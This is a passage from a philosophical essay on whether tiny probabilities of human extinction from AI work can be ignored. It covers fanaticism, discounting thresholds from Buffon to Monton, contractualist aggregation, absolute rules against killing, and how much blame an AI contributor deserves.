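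The same reasoning looks much worse when the probability is far smaller and the stakes grow to match. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares a charity that would certainly save a thousand lives with research into a mythical substance that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, a million times as much as the charity, but it will almost certainly fail.

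### What fanaticism means

Fanaticism is the view that such a trade can be worth making at any probability. For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. Russell also defines a negative version for harms. For any finite loss x and any p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that suffering x for certain is better than running a chance p of suffering y. An AI contributor who gives up a career to avoid a tiny chance of extinction is making the negative kind of choice.

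Both definitions cover every probability, however small. Someone can therefore give a one-in-a-million chance of extinction its full weight and still reject fanaticism, for example by ignoring only chances below one in a trillion.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of attractive choices can end in a fanatical one. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade gives you ten times as many years and lowers your chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

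After ten trades, you have a 99% chance of living another ten billion years. After 693 trades, your chance is below one half, and after about 13,800 it is one in a million. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10^50,000 years, so you will almost certainly die that night.

To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades or deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Refusing a trade means that, at some point, no increase in the prize could make up for a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting it, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Accepting every trade but denying that the last ticket is better than the first means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and fanaticism (which they call recklessness) implausible. They add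 that timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for harms, since extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

The devil couldn't go nearly as far if he were offering to save people now alive. Starting with one life and multiplying by ten each time, he would run out of people after nine trades, when the ticket would still have a 99% chance of working. With smaller increases he could make more trades. But once the chance fell below 1 in 8.3 billion, a ticket to save everyone alive would be worth less in expectation than the one certain life he first offered.

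### Lives on a distant planet

Another argument reaches fanaticism without assuming that anyone should maximize expected value. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* sets out a version of it, which she credits to the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. It uses two principles:

- Stochastic dominance: if option A is at least as likely as option B to do at least this well, whatever level we pick, and more likely at some level, then A is better.
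- Separability: uncertainty about what happens in distant places that you can't affect makes no difference to which of your options is better.

Suppose you can create one happy life for certain, or take a 2% chance of creating 99. Suppose also that the number of happy lives on a distant planet depends on the same random event, as in this invented example:

| | 2% chance | 1% chance for each of 98 cases |
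|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 99 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1, 2, 3 … 98 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2, 3, 4 … 99 |
| Risky option plus planet | 99 | 1, 2, 3 … 98 |

The argument then takes three steps:

1. Both options give a 1% chance of each total from 2 to 98. The safe option gives a 2% chance of a total of 1 and a 1% chance of 99, while the risky option gives a 1% chance of 1 and a 2% chance of 99.
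2. The risky option therefore moves a 1% chance from the worst total to the best one and changes nothing else, so by stochastic dominance it is better when we include the planet.
3. By separability, the planet makes no difference to the ranking, so the risky option is also better on its own.

A similar example works for any probability above zero if the prize is large enough. For a one-in-a-million chance, a prize of about two million lives is enough. Multiplying all the numbers of lives by a thousand gives the same result for a thousand certain lives.

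Russell shows, however, that the two principles contradict each other when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. A good lottery gives 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A poor lottery has the same probabilities but gives one life fewer each time (1, 3, 7, and so on). Stochastic dominance implies that the good lottery is better, and separability then implies that holding the good lottery both here and on the distant planet is better than holding the poor one in both places.

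Now we also toss a penny. If it lands heads, the poor lottery here gives 1 life, and the poor lottery on the planet gives twice the good lottery's prize, minus 1. If it lands tails, the two places switch. Each poor lottery still has a one-half chance of giving 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7. But together they always give twice the good lottery's prize, the same as two good lotteries. The good pair can't be both better than the poor pair and equal to it.

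Defenders of fanaticism can limit separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, or to lotteries that are independent of what happens far away. Either limit removes the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. But it is hard to see why someone who rejects unlimited separability should accept a limited version, since the same reasons seem to support both. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

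Kosonen adds that fanatics can end up paying to keep something they could have kept for free. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for a lottery that always gives one life more than the good lottery. Once they learn their prize, which will be finite, they will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the good lottery, because they value that ticket above any finite prize. Foreseeing this, they will pay $50 in advance to make the swap impossible.

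These problems arise from lotteries with no upper limit on the prize. A calculation about 8.3 billion people involves no such lottery, so the problems weaken the case for fanaticism but don't show that a contributor may ignore a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

### Thresholds from Buffon to Monton

The usual alternative to fanaticism is small-probability discounting, treating chances below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century to explain why nobody would pay much to play a coin game like the good lottery above, even though its expected value is infinite. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death.

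The French naturalist Buffon chose a threshold of one in 10,000 in 1777. According to his mortality tables, this was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on any given day, and Buffon thought such a man had no fear of it (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*). *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports the thresholds of Condorcet and Monton. The last column of the table below shows the most expected deaths that someone could ignore under each threshold if 8.3 billion lives were at stake.

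| Who proposed it | Threshold | Basis | Expected deaths one could ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day | 830,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's | 57,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Between the chances of 50 and 51 tails in a row | 0.000004 |

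A chance of one in a million is a hundredth of Buffon's threshold, about a seventh of Condorcet's, and two billion times Monton's. Buffon and Condorcet would therefore let the AI contributor treat the 8,300 expected deaths as zero, but Monton would not.

Buffon's reason for his threshold is a poor guide to the AI case. A man who doesn't worry about dying today is ignoring a risk only to himself and only for one day. Over a year, the same daily chance adds up to 3.6%. If everyone alive faced that daily chance, about 830,000 people would die every day, nearly five times as many as now.

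Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason. This seems acceptable for someone deciding how much to pay for a lottery ticket, but less so for someone who puts other people at risk. Two engineers who did the same work could disagree about whether its expected death toll was 8,300 or zero, only because they had chosen different thresholds.

Kosonen also doubts that any threshold rules out all and only the objectionable gambles. Someone with a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion would still give up any certain good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a big enough prize. That is hardly less fanatical than taking such a gamble at slightly longer odds.

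People who discount small probabilities also ignore differences between risks below the threshold. In one of Barrington's examples, a doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 can inject a patient with either of two vaccines. One has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and the other is a hundred times as dangerous, but the doctor has no reason to prefer the safer one. An engineer who used Condorcet's threshold would be indifferent between a job that carried 83 expected deaths and one that carried 8,300. If the engineer used small chances to break ties, they would choose the safer job, but an extra dollar of salary would be enough to make them choose the more dangerous one.

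Discounters also ignore the size of a harm when its probability is below the threshold. Barrington imagines a car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear warheads if the driver hits somebody. Most people ignore the chance of hitting someone on the way to work, but if this were their only car, they should probably stay at home. A discounter who is willing to drive an ordinary car would be just as willing to drive this one. Parfit used the example of the nuclear engineer to make the same point, that the number of people at risk should matter.

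### When everyone ignores the same danger

Suppose that 100,000 contributors each raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that their effects add up, which they may not. Together they raise the chance by ten percentage points, or 830 million expected deaths. Yet if each contributor correctly applies Buffon's threshold, each counts their own expected harm as zero. The same happens if each instead has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which makes the combined chance about 9.5%.

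Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many crews could each try to deflect it. Each would give up little by trying, but has only a tiny chance of success. If three million crews try, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. But if every crew ignores its own chance, none will try, and the asteroid will almost certainly hit.

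People can also lose sight of a large risk by dividing it among its victims. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot seems to benefit each of them, although the bullet will probably hit somebody. Extinction leaves less room for this mistake because it would kill everyone together, but its risk can still be divided in other ways.

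### How the grouping of possibilities changes the verdict

Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore any outcome less likely than 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each outcome has a probability of only 0.2%, so she may ignore both and fire, even though her missile is just as likely as his to kill civilians and would kill 100 on average if it malfunctioned.

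A contributor could use the same trick to dismiss a much larger danger. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next ten years, the chance on any given day is about 1 in 36,500. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would ignore the entire risk.

Barrington shows that lowering the threshold when someone divides the possibilities more finely doesn't solve the problem. A third commander, Morris, has a missile with slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he is allowed to fire it. Suppose that a successful test also wins him one of a thousand equally likely prizes. Each prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so every possible outcome is below the threshold and he would have to ignore them all. If he lowers the threshold enough to count the prizes, he must count the malfunction too. He is therefore allowed to fire the missile only if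 there are no prizes.

A better remedy, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and cut off only the two ends, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. Splitting an outcome into less likely ones doesn't change the ranking, so listing extinction day by day no longer lets anyone ignore it.

Tail discounting with Buffon's threshold would leave the running example almost unchanged. Suppose extinction is the worst outcome, and its chance is 10% without the contributor and 10.0001% with them. Cutting 0.01 percentage points from the bad end leaves 9.99% and 9.9901%. The difference is still one in a million, and the expected deaths are still about 8,300. But if the chance of extinction were zero without the contributor and one in a million with them, the cut would remove the whole risk. Even that small risk might count if some futures could be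 worse than extinction. Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance of a future with so much suffering that it would be worse, and extinction would then be too near the middle of the ranking to cut.

Tail discounting has drawbacks too. Kosonen shows that people who use it will sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, as fanatics do. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting, including this one, either gives similarly fanatical results or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the problem.

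A contributor who wants to ignore the 8,300 deaths needs a different method, one that discards any sufficiently improbable case in which their own choice makes the difference. But this can lead to choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Kosonen imagines two programs for settling space and someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold just above 2%. Without either program, humanity will last a billion years. Program 1 has a 3% chance of extending this to two billion and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. Program 2 has a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The outcomes depend on the same events in such a way that Program 1 always does at least as well. But someone who ignores both chances of five billion years will choose Program 2, because it has the higher chance of two billion.

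### Counting what the group can do

Monton and Nicholas Smith, who both defend discounting, suggest that people who will face a series of similar choices should consider the total probability across all of them. Kosonen extends this to groups, so that before ignoring a small chance, people should ask whether the combined chance for everyone in their position is too large to ignore. This is the best reply to the accumulation problem. It implies that none of the 100,000 AI contributors may ignore their own part, because together they raise the risk by ten percentage points.

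However, this makes what one person should do depend on how many others there are, even if the others are far away and their actions don't change the effect of that person's act. A lone contributor could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but one of 100,000 contributors with the same chance could not. It also requires deciding who belongs to the group, and whether the other members must be refusing to ignore their chances as well.

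Kosonen concludes that discounting small probabilities gives people no good excuse for ignoring existential risk. If they should consider what their group can do together, the chance of preventing a disaster is not negligible. If considering the group makes no sense, discounting leads groups into disasters they could have prevented, which is a reason to reject discounting. This is a strong argument against AI workers who excuse themselves this way, since thousands of them are in similar positions. It is weaker against someone whose position is unique.

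### Two reasons a chance can be small

A group doesn't always have a larger chance of making a difference than one of its members. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over some money. Kosonen points out that even if a vast number of people paid, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be tiny, because they would all be relying on the same mugger having magical powers.

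An AI contributor's risk shift can be small because the contributor is unlikely to be decisive, or because the danger is unlikely to exist at all:

| | Chance that the danger is real | Chance that one contributor is decisive if it is | Risk shift | Expected deaths | Most that 100,000 such people could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely danger, small role | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 8,300 | 10 percentage points |
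| Doubtful danger, decisive role | 1 in a million | certain | 1 in a million | 8,300 | 1 in a million |

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* similarly distinguishes ignoring low objective chances, such as the chance of a long run of tails, from ignoring low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. It defends the latter. We know fairly precisely how unlikely 50 tails in a row are, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish between a one-in-10¹⁵ and a one-in-10²⁰ chance that a mugger has magical powers, and the mugger can always promise a larger reward.

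On this view, only doubtful dangers lead to fanaticism. A voter in a close state, or one of 100,000 contributors to a likely disaster, is taking part in something that will probably matter a great deal to somebody, while a person who pays the mugger almost certainly is not. Kosonen retells a version of the mugger story in which the threat is extinction. A stranger in a pub claims that a secret group is preparing a deadly disease. He says that the brewery that makes his favorite ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so you can save humanity by buying him a pint. Hardly anyone would think that his claim deserved as much attention as a real one-in-a-million contribution to a likely disaster.

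But doubtful dangers can accumulate too. In another of Kosonen's asteroid cases, many asteroids are approaching the Earth, and each crew can target only one. Each asteroid is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. If every crew ignores its asteroid because it will probably miss, the Earth will probably be hit. Similarly, if society faced 100,000 unrelated dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being real and fatal, ignoring all of them would mean accepting a 9.5% chance of extinction.

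*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives a more general reason to count both kinds of small chance in full. Zhao argues in it that when people consider the whole series of decisions they face, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. This works if the series is long enough for some of the gambles to pay off. Kosonen describes a case where the series is too short. Satan makes humanity 20 million offers in a row, and each time humanity accepts, everyone suffers for 50 years unless his coin lands heads. The chance of even one heads in the whole series is one in a googolplex, so always accepting would almost certainly bring a billion years of torture with no benefit.

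The distinction between doubtful and likely dangers is therefore useful but not absolute. A danger should count when there is a reasonable chance that it, or another danger people would ignore for the same reason, is real.

### Is the danger from AI too doubtful to count?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 by comparing the arrival of superhuman AI with other cases, including the arrival of humans among other large animals, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, other suggested causes of human extinction, and the rate of serious defects in consumer products. The comparisons suggest a chance between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on which are chosen and how they are combined. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, though most of the comparisons don't suggest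 that extinction is more likely than not.

The comparisons give very different results. Over 50 years, the weighted average is 6.7% for species that died out after a much more capable one appeared, but about 0.005% for other suggested causes of human extinction. The comparison with inventions gives about 4%, but this depends heavily on the starting assumption because no invention has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers the results as starting points to adjust.

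The bottom of the range, one in 10,000, equals Buffon's threshold, which is by far the highest in the table. Someone who accepts the range therefore can't use any of the three thresholds to dismiss the danger itself, though one contributor's part in it might still fall below them. A shift of one in a million is only 1/167,000 of a total risk of one in six, but it is a hundredth of a total risk of one in 10,000. If 100,000 contributors each added an equal amount of risk, the expected deaths per contributor would be about 13,800 at the top of the range and eight at the bottom.

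A forecaster who puts the total risk from AI below one in a million doubts the danger itself, and one contributor's chance of being decisive makes the change in risk even smaller. That forecaster could consistently ignore AI risk while agreeing that contributors to a more likely disaster should count their share of the risk.

### Where the calculation becomes fanatical

A shift of 1 in 8.3 billion causes one expected death among people now alive. If we also count future people, the shift needed is proportionally smaller. This table's last column converts each chance into time, assuming, as before, that advanced AI arriving a year sooner adds one percentage point of risk.

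| Lives at stake | Chance that gives one expected death | How much sooner AI would have to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 seconds |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00003 seconds |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| 10⁵⁴ | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ seconds |

The running example, with 8.3 billion lives at stake, is far from fanaticism. Its one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, and someone who used Monton's threshold would count all of them. If 10⁵⁴ lives were at stake, an act could cause one expected death by changing the risk by far less than any proposed threshold.

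A contributor who shifts the risk by one in a million might still appeal to 10⁵⁴ future lives, but then the improbable part is that such a future will come about. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the contributor could count those lives only if that future had at least a 1 in 2 billion chance, because that chance is multiplied by one in a million. Many people would find it hard to say whether a universe full of digital minds is more or less likely than 1 in 2 billion.

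Estimating the smallest shifts is harder still. Suppose a researcher works 8,000 hours over four years and brings AI forward by an hour, as in the earlier estimate. If nobody else would have done the work, that averages one expected death for every 50 minutes. Nobody could tell whether a particular 50 minutes of work raised or lowered the risk, but there is some evidence about the average, such as how fast the field is moving and how many people work in it.

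There is no such evidence for a shift of 10⁻⁵⁴. The corresponding time, 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ seconds, is shorter than the Planck time, the scale at which known physics stops applying. A researcher who stops to tie a shoelace might change the arrival of AI by far more than that, in either direction. To choose between two acts because of such a small difference, the researcher would need to know how each affects the chance of extinction to 54 decimal places. Someone who accepts fanaticism in principle could therefore have no reason to prefer one act to the other.

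## Whether expected deaths carry the blame of killing

If someone kills 8,300 people picked at random from everyone alive, each person has a one-in-a-million chance beforehand of being a victim. The AI contributor in the running example exposes everyone to the same added risk, and the expected number of deaths is the same. Yet the killer is a mass murderer, and few people would call the contributor one.

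Blame depends on what a person intends, what they know and why they take the risk, as well as on how many deaths they can be expected to cause. An AI contributor and a murderer can therefore deserve different blame for the same number of expected deaths. A contributor who knowingly adds to the danger is more like a reckless driver than a murderer, and some contributors aren't reckless at all.

### Four questions about one act

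The comparison with killing runs together four questions:

1. How bad is the prospect that the act creates?
2. Is the act wrong?
3. Does it wrong any particular person, who could then complain about it?
4. How much blame does the person who did it deserve?

The figure of 8,300 is relevant only to the question about the prospect, and the answers to the other questions need not follow from it. In "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbor's death. She held that turning on the stove was permissible, but that she ought not to have caused the death. These claims are hard to reconcile, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. Whether or not both are true, she deserves little or no blame for the death.

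A person can also wrong someone without injuring them. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth has plausibly wronged Adam even though he is uninjured. Whether the risk itself harmed him is a separate question.

Suppose Beth had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing Adam. The next table compares her with Parfit's nuclear engineer, the AI contributor and the random killer.

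| | Chance of causing any deaths | Expected deaths | Added risk to each person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear engineer | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |
| AI contributor | 1 in a million | 8,300 | 1 in a million |
| Random killer | certain | 8,300 | 1 in a million |

Beth's expected death toll is about an eight-millionth of the contributor's, but the police would arrest her, not the contributor. She exposed Adam to a thousand times as much risk as the contributor adds for any one person, and for no good reason. The random killer matches the contributor in both expected deaths and risk to each person, so neither measure can explain why murder is worse.

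### One more chance in a million for everyone

The contributor's work adds to each person's risk of dying by about as much as the average person's risk of dying from any cause in the next 70 minutes. That is still a chance of death, unlike the speck of poison in Kawall's example, which is harmless. The disagreement is about whether the small complaints of 8.3 billion people add up to a large one.

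Utilitarians add them, which gives 8,300 deaths. The usual objection is that adding lets trivial losses outweigh a life. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) gives an example in which you can either save Jones's life or cure a billion people's headaches. Most of us think you should save Jones, however many headaches you could cure instead.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, avoid adding. They hold that an act is right if we can justify it to each person, so they look for whoever has the strongest individual complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extends this to uncertain harms by reducing each complaint in proportion to the chance of the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we choose a vaccine:

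- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 gives 999,000 children full health but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

About 1,000 children die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, but Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10 to a child and a life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 in expectation, so anyone choosing for a single child would pick it. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell every child, whatever happens, that we did what was in their own best interest, which we could not tell the 1,000 children whom we knew Vaccine 3 would not save.

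On this view, each person's complaint against the AI contributor is only a millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death. A researcher who had to give up a career would seem to have a stronger complaint. The result would be the same if the work endangered eight people instead of 8.3 billion. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, similarly finds that work to reduce catastrophic risk usually satisfies only very weak individual claims. But she discusses helping people in the far future, and people may have a stronger claim against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to help them.

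Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much importance to whether we know who the victim is. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them bulletproof. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose hostages will survive with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint is by far the strongest, and you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

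This is a good objection to the general theory, but extinction has no hidden Zeta, because everyone would die. Two other difficulties matter more for the AI contributor.

One difference is that the vaccine gamble is good for every child, whereas faster AI is not good for everyone. On the earlier assumptions, bringing AI forward by an hour adds 1.1 in a million to each person's chance of dying. Even if AI then prevented all deaths, a healthy 20-year-old with a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400 would avoid a risk of only 0.08 in a million. An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly death rate would avoid 11 in a million. The engineer could tell the 85-year-old, but not the 20-year-old, that the gamble was in her interest.

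The other difficulty is that contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably reject, and a principle applies to everyone. Each person has a strong complaint against a principle that lets all 100,000 contributors in the earlier example go ahead, even though nobody has a strong complaint against any single contributor.

Dougherty shows how tolerating one small risk at a time can conflict with refusing to trade a life for headaches. A patient has swallowed poison. One antidote will certainly save him but leave him with a headache. Another will also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case he dies. It seems fine to bring him the riskier antidote, and so to do the same for each patient after him. Over a long enough series, about one patient in every billion will almost certainly die so that the rest can avoid headaches, which is the trade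 that seemed wrong in Jones's case. Dougherty doesn't know which belief to give up.

In the extinction case, unlike the long series, the deaths would come all together or not at all. If 8.3 billion people each faced an independent one-in-a-million risk, about 8,300 of them would almost certainly die. The AI contributor will almost certainly kill nobody and so, unlike someone who chose Vaccine 2, isn't knowingly sacrificing anyone.

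That counts in the contributor's favor, but extinction would also leave nobody to compensate. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualism cannot explain why victims of permitted risks should receive compensation. Anyone who thinks driving is permissible partly because insurers pay the injured cannot defend a risk of extinction in that way.

### Applying a rule against killing to a risk

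Many people think that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good than harm. That rule is hard to apply to risks, because almost anything we do might kill someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers absolute rules, which no amount of benefit can outweigh. If an act has a probability p of breaking such a rule, there are three ways to treat it:

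- Forbid the act whenever p is above zero. This rules out almost everything, including turning on a stove.
- Forbid the act only when p is 100%. The rule then almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.
- Forbid the act when p is above some threshold. This is the most natural answer, but it leads to a paradox.

Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a researcher could take on two projects, each adding 0.6 in a million to the chance of killing everyone. Each project is permissible whether or not the researcher does the other. Doing both adds 1.2 in a million, which is forbidden. But two acts that are each permissible regardless of the other should be permissible together.

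AI companies could make the same mistake with each new model. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's statement that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

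Huemer considers three replies to the paradox. The first is to make the rule absolute only for intentional harm, since people usually know what they intend. An AI contributor who intends no deaths would not break that rule. But the problem returns when someone intentionally harms a person who may or may not be innocent, as a court does when it punishes a defendant.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that the second project becomes wrong once the researcher has done the first. Huemer argues against this using the example of criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would push the total risk far above it. If each jury had to count the risks that other juries had taken, the standard of proof would keep rising. If jurors counted only the risks they had taken themselves,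 a jury that had already convicted one defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty for the next, while a new jury needed only 95%.

These consequences are absurd for trials, but less so for AI. Each trial endangers a different defendant, whereas every AI contributor endangers the same 8.3 billion people. A government could sensibly cap the total risk to humanity and refuse permission to anyone whose work would push the risk above the cap. A researcher who arrives after the cap is reached would not be a worse person than those who arrived earlier.

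The remaining reply limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer imagines Joe, a soldier who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant. Joe could also end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying that city, which would kill a million innocent people. Under a limit of 10% per person, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city. The random killer of 8,300 people would also stay within a limit of one in a million per person, so a per-person limit can't be the whole rule against killing.

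Huemer prefers to give up absolute rules. If the reason against killing someone has a large but finite weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of killing them has weight pW. For the AI contributor, that is a millionth of W for each person. Adding the weights across 8.3 billion people, which a contractualist would not do, gives 8,300W. A strict rule against killing can therefore require a larger benefit than utilitarianism would. If killing one person were as bad as failing to save ten, the work would have to save 83,000 lives in expectation to be justified.

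Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger violates the stranger's rights even if the gun doesn't fire. This remains true if the player picks the gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, so that the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. Making toast also poses a small risk to neighbors' lives, but it doesn't violate anyone's rights.

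Smith suggests that the difference is how much explanation a death would need. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so a fatal shot is a normal result of roulette. A fatal toaster fire would need a further cause, such as bad wiring or a gas leak. This distinction fits the examples, but it would not settle the AI case, because people disagree about what is normal. Building superhuman AI resembles roulette if the AI will escape human control unless someone solves a still-unsolved problem, since extinction would then need no special explanation. It is more like making toast if extinction would take a long series of unlikely failures.

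### What might reduce the blame

The most obvious difference between the contributor and the random killer is that the contributor doesn't want anyone to die. That is a good defense against a charge of murder, but not against one of recklessness. Beth doesn't want to hit Adam either. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play Russian roulette on someone because a third party will make him toast in return. He doesn't want to endanger the victim, but he is hardly better than a man who does it for the thrill. The same criticism would apply to a nuclear engineer who ignored a known fault to finish work early.

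Other people's later choices are a more useful defense. Nobody stands between Beth's car and Adam, but inspectors may catch the engineer's mistake, and executives decide whether to release what an AI researcher helps to build. Smith thinks people are less responsible for harms that depend on independent factors outside their knowledge and control. But a worker can foresee many of these choices, and the estimate of risk should already include them. If a fault would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and inspectors catch 99 out of 100 such faults, the remaining chance is one in a million. The engineer can't divide that by 100 again to account for the inspectors. Blaming an inspector who misses the fault doesn't reduce the engineer's blame either, just as blaming one joint wrongdoer in court doesn't reduce another's.

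Honest doubt about whether an act raises or lowers the risk can remove almost all blame. A driver who reasonably believed that his beer was alcohol-free deserves little blame for driving after drinking it. He deserves more if he avoided reading the label because he wanted to drive. An engineer might reasonably believe that a nuclear plant will save more people from coal smoke than it puts at risk. An AI safety researcher who has looked for evidence on both sides, and still thinks the work lowers the risk, may be mistaken without being reckless. Someone who makes models more capable and has never asked whether that raises the risk is more like the driver who avoided reading the label.

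The last possible excuse is that no catastrophe happens. Suppose another drunk driver makes the same choices as Beth but hits and kills a pedestrian who steps off the curb. Courts will punish that driver far more severely, although the two differed only in luck. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. If people deserve blame only for what they can control, both drivers deserve equal blame, and so does a third who drove the same way down an empty street without knowing it was empty.

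People who think that results affect blame can say that the contributor will almost certainly turn out like Beth. But they could learn little from the result. If the chance of extinction was 10% without the contributor and 10.0001% with them, and extinction then happened, there would be only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that this contributor had made the difference, and nobody would be alive to assign blame. For AI work, blame can guide behavior only if it depends on the choice rather than the outcome. The same is nearly true of Parfit's engineer, though survivors could investigate a reactor accident and might find the faulty part.

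### What might increase the blame

Taking a risk is worse if you know about it. Beth knows she has been drinking, and an engineer who has read the test results has less excuse than one who received false ones. But people can't escape blame by refusing to find out. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, they thought it very unlikely but left some doubt, and the project went ahead. One can criticize the decision to go ahead and still think that not checking would have been far worse.

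Pay affects whether someone had a good enough reason for a dangerous act, though it doesn't make the act more dangerous. If a friend pays Beth $50 to drive him home while she is drunk, the money hardly excuses her. If he is dying and no ambulance can reach him, she may deserve no blame. A nuclear engineer's salary seems unobjectionable when the people living near the reactor also get its electricity. An AI contributor who earns a large salary while everyone else bears nearly all the risk needs to be able to point to some benefit for those people too. Giving up the salary would remove a bad motive but wouldn't change the risk.

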